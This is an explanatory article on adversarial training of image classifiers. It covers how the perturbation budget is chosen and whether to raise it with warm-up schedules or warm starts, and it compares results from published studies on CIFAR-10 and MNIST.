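# Raising the perturbation budget during adversarial training: schedules, attack settings and computational cost

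## Adversarial training and the perturbation budget

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to answer correctly even when someone has deliberately altered its input to cause a mistake. During training, an algorithm changes each image in the most harmful way it can find, and the model learns from the changed images. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the algorithm can change each image. Practitioners usually fix the budget before training begins, but some methods start with a small budget and raise it during training.

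Changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same, but the network GoogLeNet put it in a different class. Researchers call the shift a perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example.

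Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small shift matters because its effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and summing the results. Raising every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε, raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the score therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same method to work.

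Conventional training gives no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes. The network correctly classified 95.01% of the unmodified test images and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

### The objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as one problem with two nested parts:

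$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution of these pairs. The network's weights are θ, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The perturbation is δ, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the allowed δ that gives the highest loss. 𝔼 averages these worst-case losses over the data, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that average.

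Each training step runs an attack on a batch of images, holds the resulting perturbations fixed and makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

S is normally a ball around the image, containing every perturbation δ whose size in a chosen norm is at most the budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value of every pixel change at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Many papers write this budget as ε = 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of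 the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the conventional ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for these images.

### From one gradient step to many

The cheapest way to attack the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

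$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, not the weights. For each pixel value, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, which is all that's needed under an ℓ∞ budget because each value can move by the full ε regardless of how far the others move. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step.

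The loss is not exactly linear in the input, and at large budgets the difference makes FGSM training fail. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. It scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against an attack that took several smaller steps. The network had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss; in effect the attack climbs.) It has two settings of its own, the step size α and the number of attack iterations K, and it runs as follows:

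1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ, and take its sign.
3. Add α times that sign to δ.
4. Project δ back onto the ball: for ℓ∞, clip any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K iterations are complete, then train on x + δ.

For example, if a single colour value is 100 and the budget is 8 levels, the allowed range is 92 to 108. With a step size of 2 and a random start at 103, an attack whose gradient keeps pointing upward moves the value to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots or misses.

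The random start varies the attack, so the network does not train on the same perturbation of an image every epoch. One start per batch seems to be enough, because when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, it reached many different perturbations with very similar losses.

Their CIFAR-10 recipe used 7 iterations with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 10 iterations with the same step size and budget. Each iteration needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K iterations takes about K + 1 of these passes per update instead of one.

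### What robust accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Behind both lies a property of each individual image, its margin. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer:

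$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

An image that the model already misclassifies has a margin of zero. An image is robust at budget ε when its margin is larger than ε, so true robust accuracy is the share of such images. Computing exact margins for large networks takes too much computation, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound that falls as the attack improves. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, all at ε = 8/255.

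Running PGD for more steps does not always correct inflated robustness estimates. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these estimates to standard PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. The fixed step size leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre loss. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident, so a defence can appear robust merely because its outputs are large.

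AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that the user does not tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

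Croce and Hein applied this to 49 published models in 2020. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group held up fairly well, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, although the cross-entropy attack alone left its accuracy at 89.48%.

AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness, and models still score lower under it than under PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an ImageNet model with 52.2% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack. A gain of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a training method improves robustness.

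### Why the budget is hard to choose

A model trained at a small budget has little resistance to larger attacks. Raising the budget costs clean accuracy, and beyond some point the network stops learning altogether. Ding and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at several fixed budgets and tested each model against a large pool of PGD attacks:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
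|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. It improved robustness by 10 points at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. At 24/255, the network did about as well as guessing among ten classes. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in small networks, which learned to predict one fixed class under PGD training even though they could learn the task without adversarial training. So whether a budget is too large depends on the network as well as the data.

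Larger networks and more training data have since reduced the trade-off but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with conventionally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 5.9 points below that of the best conventional classifier. Compared with conventional models of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of clean accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

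There is also a limit that training cannot remove, because the objective assumes that the label y remains correct after the perturbation, and a large enough budget breaks that assumption. Mądry and colleagues point out that with ε above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Even at the much smaller budget of 8/255, some labels stop being correct. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study in 2024 on images that AutoAttack had perturbed at this budget and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. People scored around 90% on attacked data, so 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible goal.

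The most principled argument for choosing a perturbation budget supports only a very small one. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to one. They used 0.25 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after much larger changes. Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now ranks models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 4/255 on ImageNet, and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

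Shared perturbation budgets are worth keeping because they make results comparable, but that is little reason to think they are right for a given application. Ding and colleagues call the usual choice arbitrary because it assumes that perturbations of this size are imperceptible, an assumption that experiments had already contradicted.

### Curriculum learning, and what a curriculum can vary

The idea of raising the budget gradually draws on curriculum learning, which trains a model on easier material before harder material. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They suggested that a curriculum works like a continuation method, an optimization technique that solves an easy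 version of a problem and then gradually changes it into the real one, starting each step from the previous solution.

The budget fits this picture well. At ε = 0 the adversarial objective is the ordinary training objective, and because each larger ball contains the smaller ones, the worst-case loss for any given weights cannot fall as ε grows. However, continuation methods can still end in a poor solution, so the analogy does not guarantee a good one.

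Evidence from curricula in other settings is not strong enough to settle in advance whether raising the perturbation budget gradually will help. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) found only marginal benefits on standard benchmarks, but real gains when training time was short or the data were noisy. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random order when training language models on deductive reasoning, while *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found that easy-to-hard order helps on the hardest material if the pacing and the endpoint are right.

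In adversarial training, a curriculum can act on three quantities. A budget schedule changes the perturbation budget ε, which is the same for every image in a given epoch and grows towards the target across epochs.

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, instead hold ε fixed and increase the number of attack iterations. They start with zero iterations, which means training on clean images, and add more whenever validation accuracy has not improved for ten epochs.

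Ding and colleagues set each image's budget to the current estimate of that image's margin, so one batch can contain both very small and very large perturbations.

Attack effort and perturbation budget are easy to confuse in practice, because an attack that takes a few small steps may be unable to use the whole budget. For example, two steps of 2/255 from the original image can reach a distance of at most 4/255, even if ε is larger. Cai and colleagues avoid this by setting the step size to ε/K, where K is the number of steps, so even a one-step attack can reach the edge of the ε-ball.

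## The case for starting small and raising the budget

Two arguments support raising the perturbation budget during training. First, when the budget is larger than an image's margin, a training step can reduce the adversarial loss and still leave the image easier to attack. Second, a large budget makes the loss harder for gradient descent to minimize, especially in the first epochs. Both arguments imply that a schedule should matter most when the target budget is large.

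### How a training step changes the margin

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Ding and colleagues state the margin argument using the logit margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class:

$$L(\delta,\theta)=\max_{j\neq y} f_\theta^{\,j}(x+\delta)-f_\theta^{\,y}(x+\delta)$$

Here $f_\theta^{\,j}$ is the score of class j. The loss is negative when the model is right, positive when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary, so the margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to zero.

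Adversarial training does not act on the margin directly. Each step tries to lower the worst loss that an attacker can reach within the budget ε. Call that worst loss ρ* before the step. If the step succeeds, every perturbation within the budget now gives a loss below ρ*, so an attacker who wants to reach ρ* again has to go further than before. The step has therefore increased the distance to the loss level ρ*. What this does for the margin depends on the budget:

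- If ε equals the margin, ρ* is zero. The distance to ρ* is the margin itself, so the margin grows.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ* is negative. The loss has to pass ρ* on its way up to zero, so the distance to ρ* is a lower bound on the margin, and the step raises that lower bound.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ* is positive. The loss passes zero on its way up to ρ*, so the distance to ρ* is only an upper bound on the margin. The step raises the upper bound, and the margin can go either way.

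Training with a budget larger than the margin can shrink the margin, as an example with a single input value shows. Let δ be the perturbation in units of 1/255, and suppose the loss is δ − 4. The loss reaches zero at δ = 4, so the margin is 4. If the training budget is 8, the worst loss within the budget is 4, at δ = 8. Now suppose a training step changes the loss to 0.6δ − 1.8. The worst loss within the budget falls from 4 to 3, as training intends. But the new loss reaches zero at δ = 3, so the margin has shrunk from 4 to 3, even though the distance to a loss of 4 has grown from 8 to about 9.7.

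This step raises the loss at δ = 2 from −2 to −0.6, so training at a budget of 2 would not have favoured it. A smaller budget can favour such steps, which makes it attractive early in training, when most margins are small.

However, the guarantee is weak when the budget is below the margin. Suppose a step at a budget of 2 changes the loss from δ − 4 to 2δ − 6.2. The loss at δ = 2 falls from −2 to −2.2, but the margin also falls, from 4 to 3.1. The step guarantees only that the margin stays above 2. To guarantee larger margins, training must eventually use larger budgets, so the theorem gives a reason to raise the budget as margins grow. It doesn't prove that a model trained this way ends up more robust than one trained at the target budget throughout.

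The theorem also covers only one image and a step that lowers that image's worst loss, whereas a real training step averages over a batch and relies on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation. A misclassified image has zero margin, so any positive budget exceeds it. Because a network with random weights misclassifies about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images, no schedule can keep the budget below every margin. A schedule can only start close to ordinary training and give margins time to become positive.

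In 2018 Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images while a network trained at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Some margins grew past 2.5, but many stayed near zero throughout, and 37.8% were still below 0.05 when training finished, compared with 20.4% under the researchers' own per-image method. This is what the margin argument predicts, although some of these images may simply have been hard to classify, since the network's clean accuracy on test images was only about 65%.

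### A linear warm-up tested at large budgets

To test the idea, Ding and colleagues trained networks with a linear warm-up that they call PGDLS, for "PGD with Linear Scaling". The budget rises in a straight line from zero to the target over 50 epochs and then stays there. A full CIFAR-10 run lasted about 140 epochs, so the warm-up took up roughly the first third and ended shortly before the first cut in the learning rate. The comparison networks had the same architecture and optimizer but trained at the target budget from the first epoch. These are the 2018 results under the same large pool of PGD attacks as before:

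| Target budget | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, warm-up | Robust accuracy at 8/255, fixed | Robust accuracy at 8/255, warm-up | Robust accuracy at the target, fixed | Robust accuracy at the target, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 85.63% | 46.47% | 46.19% | 46.47% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 70.68% | 46.09% | 47.00% | 22.73% | 21.72% |
| 20/255 | 61.06% | 65.81% | 43.13% | 44.39% | 15.66% | 13.80% |
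| 24/255 | 10.90% | 58.36% | 10.34% | 41.13% | 9.69% | 9.66% |
| 28/255 | 10.00% | 50.07% | 10.00% | 34.61% | 10.00% | 7.62% |
| 32/255 | 10.00% | 38.80% | 10.00% | 24.96% | 10.00% | 6.88% |

Fixed-budget training collapsed at every target from 24/255 up, while the warm-up produced networks that had clearly learned something. The two methods tied at 8/255. At 4/255 the warm-up did slightly worse, with 63.98% robust accuracy at that budget against 66.31% for fixed-budget training.

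The last two columns show how limited the success at large budgets was. The network that warmed up to 24/255 classified 9.66% of images correctly under attacks of that size, which is no better than naming the same class every time, and the one that warmed up to 32/255 did worse. The warm-up prevented the collapse but did not make the networks robust at the target budget. It also worked poorly for robustness at 8/255, where 41.13% is about five points less than a network gets by training at 8/255 directly.

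At 16/255 and 20/255, where both methods work, the warm-up raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy at the target budget. A slightly smaller fixed budget would have a similar effect. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

The other settings show the same pattern. With ℓ2 budgets of up to 2.5 on CIFAR-10, fixed-budget training never collapsed, and the two methods' robust accuracy at the target budget differed by at most a point. On MNIST, the warm-up clearly helped. Fixed-budget training at 0.45 scored 11.35% on every test, which is the score for answering "1" to every digit. With a warm-up to 0.45, the network reached 98.89% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 93.29% at a budget of 0.3 and 87.28% at 0.4. The best fixed-budget networks trained by Ding and colleagues reached 91.76% and 77.47% at those two budgets.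 Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is an easier task, on which one schedule for all images is enough.

Later experiments confirm that fixed-budget training can work at 16/255, though the result depends heavily on the attack used in training. *SORA* (2026) compares several methods that train on one-step attacks at fixed budgets on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, N-FGSM, which adds noise before its gradient step, reached 61.20% clean accuracy and 29.23% accuracy under 10-step PGD. MultiGrad reached 74.87% clean accuracy but fell to 0.00% under PGD.

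### Why a large budget is hard to optimize

The optimization argument comes from Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, who looked at how the budget changes the loss as a function of the network's weights. They illustrate it with a model that has one input, x = 1, one weight, θ, and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). Training can lower this loss by making θ more negative. An attacker with budget ε can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attacker's best choice is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss changes abruptly at θ = 0:

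$$\text{slope just left of } 0=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2},\qquad \text{slope just right of } 0=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

Without an attacker, the slope is 0.5 on both sides of θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, it is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Gradient descent still moves left, towards better weights, but past zero the slope is less than half what it is without an attacker. With ε = 1.2, the slope on the left is −0.1, so the loss rises in both directions and the best available weight becomes θ = 0, which gives the same output for every input.

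Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to any linear classifier with several classes once the budget is large enough. In the extreme case, the attacker can turn an image into all zeros. A linear model without a constant term then gives every class the same score, so the loss is at least log K for K classes. All-zero weights achieve exactly log K, so no other weights can do better. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but these usually start from small random weights, close to the same bad solution.

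For deep networks, they derive a bound on how much the gradient can differ between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

$L_\varepsilon$ is the average worst-case loss at budget ε. The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input, respectively. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the second term vanishes and nearby weights have similar gradients. In adversarial training the second term remains no matter how close the two sets of weights are, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, and the gradient jumps with it.

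Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. Gradient descent works because the gradient at one point roughly predicts how the loss changes nearby. As the gradients scatter more, that prediction holds over a shorter distance, so the learning rate has to be chosen more carefully.

The bound describes only the worst case, so the argument depends more on the experiments. In 2020 Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at several budgets up to 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, so the weights stayed closer to their starting point and the training error fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, gradients had almost vanished in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they were larger at larger budgets, so the weights were still fluctuating when training ended.

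They also tested whether jumps in the perturbations cause this difficulty. They took a trained network, shifted its weights slightly both ways along a chosen direction, and compared the perturbations that PGD found for the two shifted networks. The perturbations were nearly the same when the direction was random, but they differed a great deal, and robust error rose quickly, when it was the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. This fits the explanation well, though it doesn't show that the jumps cause all of the difficulty.

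Small networks can also get stuck giving every image the same answer. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the network gives the same answer for all of them, and no gradient can pass back through that layer to correct it. Adversarial training makes this more likely because an attacker cannot influence a unit that always outputs zero. According to Liu and colleagues, it usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large, which may explain why the small networks of Mądry and colleagues learned to predict a single class.

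### The common schedule shapes

Liu and colleagues borrowed their remedy from learning-rate warm-up, a common practice in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first epochs. They apply the same idea to the budget, with two shapes:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

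Here d is the current epoch and D is the schedule length in epochs. Training clips the resulting value to the range from zero to the target budget, so setting $\varepsilon_{\max}$ above the target makes the budget reach the target early and stay there.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon_{\min}$ to 0, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so both schedules reach the target halfway through D. The cosine schedule spends longer at very small budgets before catching up. A quarter of the way through D, it is at about 2.3/255, while the linear schedule is at 4/255.

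A quadratic schedule, which raises the budget in proportion to (d/D)², also starts slowly. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares linear and quadratic ramps from zero in a related problem, where the perturbations apply to a network's weights instead of its inputs. The quadratic ramp did best in most settings, and the benefit of using a schedule grew with the strength of the perturbation. This fits the expectation that schedules matter more at large budgets, but the evidence is only indirect because perturbing weights is different from perturbing inputs.

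Some methods use a schedule to set only the maximum budget. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) raises this maximum for all images over training and uses a second rule to set the strength of each image's perturbation within it. The stated rationale is that the model can learn simple robust features before more complicated ones.

A periodic schedule repeats the warm-up several times. Liu and colleagues divided 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training into three periods, resetting both the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. They saved the network at the end of each period and combined the three networks' predictions. Combining them requires no extra training computation, but each prediction requires running all three networks.

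### What the warm-up gained at ordinary budgets

Liu and colleagues compared these schedules with a fixed budget in 2020, using a target of 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They tested each network with five separate attacks: two versions of PGD with a fixed step size, the two self-adjusting versions from AutoAttack, and Square Attack. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the lowest of the five robust accuracies, averaged over several runs:

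| Network | Fixed budget | Cosine warm-up | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 98.44% / 80.42% | 98.92% / 83.22% | 98.94% / 82.95% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 71.75% / 41.35% | 74.94% / 41.12% | 76.44% / 41.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.38% / 42.74% | 81.57% / 43.84% | 81.45% / 44.31% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, three periods | 71.67% / 43.44% | 76.09% / 44.20% | 78.12% / 44.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, three periods | 79.00% / 49.02% | 80.10% / 49.46% | 79.74% / 49.32% |

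At 8/255, warm-up gives a modest benefit that differs by network. VGG gained 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-18 gained 1 to 1.5 points of robustness, while the other measure barely changed in each case. Neither warm-up shape was consistently better.

The periodic results are weaker evidence for scheduling the budget than they appear, because combining three networks improves robustness by itself. ResNet-18 gained more than six points of robustness from the three-period set-up even with a fixed budget, and adding a warm-up to each period contributed less than half a point more.

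The gain on MNIST is larger, at almost three points. The results also show that weaker attacks can overstate robustness. The fixed-budget network scored 91.42% against the gradient-based PGD attack used in training but 80.42% against Square Attack, so PGD missed many harmful perturbations.

In the stronger MNIST result, Liu and colleagues trained at a target budget of 0.4 and found that both warm-ups worked over a wider range of constant learning rates than a fixed budget did. As the scattering argument predicts, the warm-ups sped up training at low learning rates and kept it from diverging at high ones.

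Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget did not have the same effect. When the budget was fixed and the learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first ten epochs, results were worse than with a budget warm-up. With final rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs went well and others failed to converge. So the benefit of a budget warm-up doesn't seem to come merely from small steps at the start.

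Network size also mattered. Liu and colleagues reduced the channels in LeNet's two convolutional layers from 32 and 64 to 8 and 16, and then to 4 and 8. Training at a fixed budget of 0.4 failed to converge for either smaller network, while both warm-ups still gave competitive results. These small networks evidently have robust solutions that training at the full budget cannot reach from a random start.

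### Starting from weights trained at a smaller budget

If training at large budgets fails because of the initial weights, a network that is already robust to small perturbations should be able to train at large ones without a gradual schedule. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. They first confirmed that training from random weights stopped working beyond a budget of about 0.35 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The loss barely fell even on the training images, so poor generalization to new images was not the cause.

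They then tried to make training work at 0.4 on MNIST by other means. They changed the random initialization, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size, the network and the settings of PGD, and nothing helped. But they only tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while Ding and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained networks at a fixed budget of 0.4 on MNIST with a rate of 0.0001. The networks and attacks also differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that a lower learning rate can sometimes replace a smaller starting budget.

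The warm start itself is simple. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at 8/255 and then continued for just five epochs at 16/255 or 32/255. On MNIST, they trained for 30 epochs at 0.3 and then five at 0.4. Their 2020 results under 200-step PGD on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 32/255 |
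|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Five epochs were enough to raise robust accuracy at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but clean accuracy fell by 12 points. Training also became possible at 32/255, but the resulting network misclassified two-thirds of unmodified images, so it has little practical use. On MNIST, the warm start raised robust accuracy at 0.4 from 15% to 90% with no loss of clean accuracy.

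These figures may be somewhat too high, because Shaeiri and colleagues did not run their stronger attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks. In one of their MNIST experiments, a weaker attack overstated robustness. After a warm start from 0.3 to 0.5, a network appeared to have 80% robust accuracy at 0.5, a budget that allows an attacker to turn every image into the same grey square. PGD with smaller steps and more iterations reduced the figure to 30%, and a version that used the full gradient instead of only its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network trained at 0.4 remained robust under the same attacks.

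Weights from ordinary training did not work as a starting point, so the network needs some robustness at the start as well as an ability to recognize the images. A warm-up from zero begins with something close to ordinary training, so this evidence suggests that the useful part is the training at intermediate budgets. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes a budget schedule for the case where only ordinary weights are available.

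To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues computed the adversarial loss along the straight line between a network's initial weights θ₀ and its final weights θ₁:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

They evaluated the loss at 200 points along this line on a batch of 512 MNIST training images. Starting from random weights, the curve was convex for small budgets, with a single bowl shape that gradient descent can follow downhill, but it stopped being convex as the budget grew. Starting from weights trained at a budget of 0.3, the curve for a larger budget was close to convex again. The loss at 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, so the networks along it remained robust at that budget.

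That is a plausible explanation of how training at a smaller budget helps with a larger one, but a straight line is only one path through a high-dimensional space, and gradient descent doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues found a related pattern using curved paths. They could easily find a low-loss path between two networks trained separately at a small budget, but at larger budgets, the paths they found crossed regions of higher loss. If good solutions are that isolated from each other, it makes sense that where training starts would have more influence on where it ends.

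A warm start is a schedule with one large jump, so its success doesn't guarantee that a gradual rise will work as well. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried raising the budget gradually from zero. This worked on MNIST, but none of the linear and exponential schedules they tested on CIFAR-10 gave good results. That conflicts with the success of Ding and colleagues at 24/255, and the networks and training set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. *FrameShield* (2025), a method for detecting unusual events in video, became unstable at fixed budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Raising the budget linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255 brought no significant improvement over a fixed budget, and the main experiments used 0.5/255 instead.

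## The case for a fixed budget, tested against rising schedules

The argument for a fixed budget is that a model should train on the problem it will face once finished. If it has to be robust at 8/255, updates at 2/255 optimize a different loss from the one that matters, and later updates may undo them. A fixed budget also has no schedule to tune, whereas a warm-up needs a length and a shape, and testing each combination takes another full training run.

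The case for a fixed budget assumes that training makes progress at the target budget from the first epoch. Ding and colleagues' fixed-budget network did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. At commonly used budgets, though, a network with random initial weights usually does learn, so a schedule is worth using only if it beats fixed-budget training.

### Residual networks trained from scratch

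Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested this on residual networks, the family of convolutional networks that includes ResNet-18. They first compared the published settings of 21 earlier methods and found them highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay (the setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero) could change robust accuracy by more than 7 points, so a new method can look good simply because its inventors used a better weight decay. To avoid this, Pang and colleagues started from one default recipe and changed one setting at a time.

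Only two of the 21 methods warmed up the attack. One was the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, which raises the number of attack iterations and leaves the budget alone. The other came from Qin and colleagues (2019), who raised the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. Pang and colleagues tried linear warm-ups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs in a 110-epoch run on CIFAR-10, also with a target of 8/255. These are their 2020 results for ResNet-18 and for WideResNet-34-10, a larger relative:

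| Warm-up | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| 10 epochs | 82.64% | 48.44% | 86.66% | 51.88% |
| 15 epochs | 82.75% | 48.17% | 86.43% | 52.06% |
| 20 epochs | 82.78% | 48.48% | 86.73% | 51.70% |

All six warm-up runs ended with slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robust accuracy than the fixed-budget run for the same network. The differences were at most 0.7 points for clean accuracy and 0.5 for robust accuracy. These maximums exceed the standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.10 points that Pang and colleagues found when they trained the same WideResNet five times with TRADES, a related method. The warm-up may therefore trade some robustness for clean accuracy, as a slightly smaller budget would. But the three comparisons for each network share one fixed-budget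 run, so a single lucky run could produce the same pattern.

Other settings had larger effects than any warm-up. For example, raising the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased its AutoAttack accuracy from 53.08% to 54.28%.

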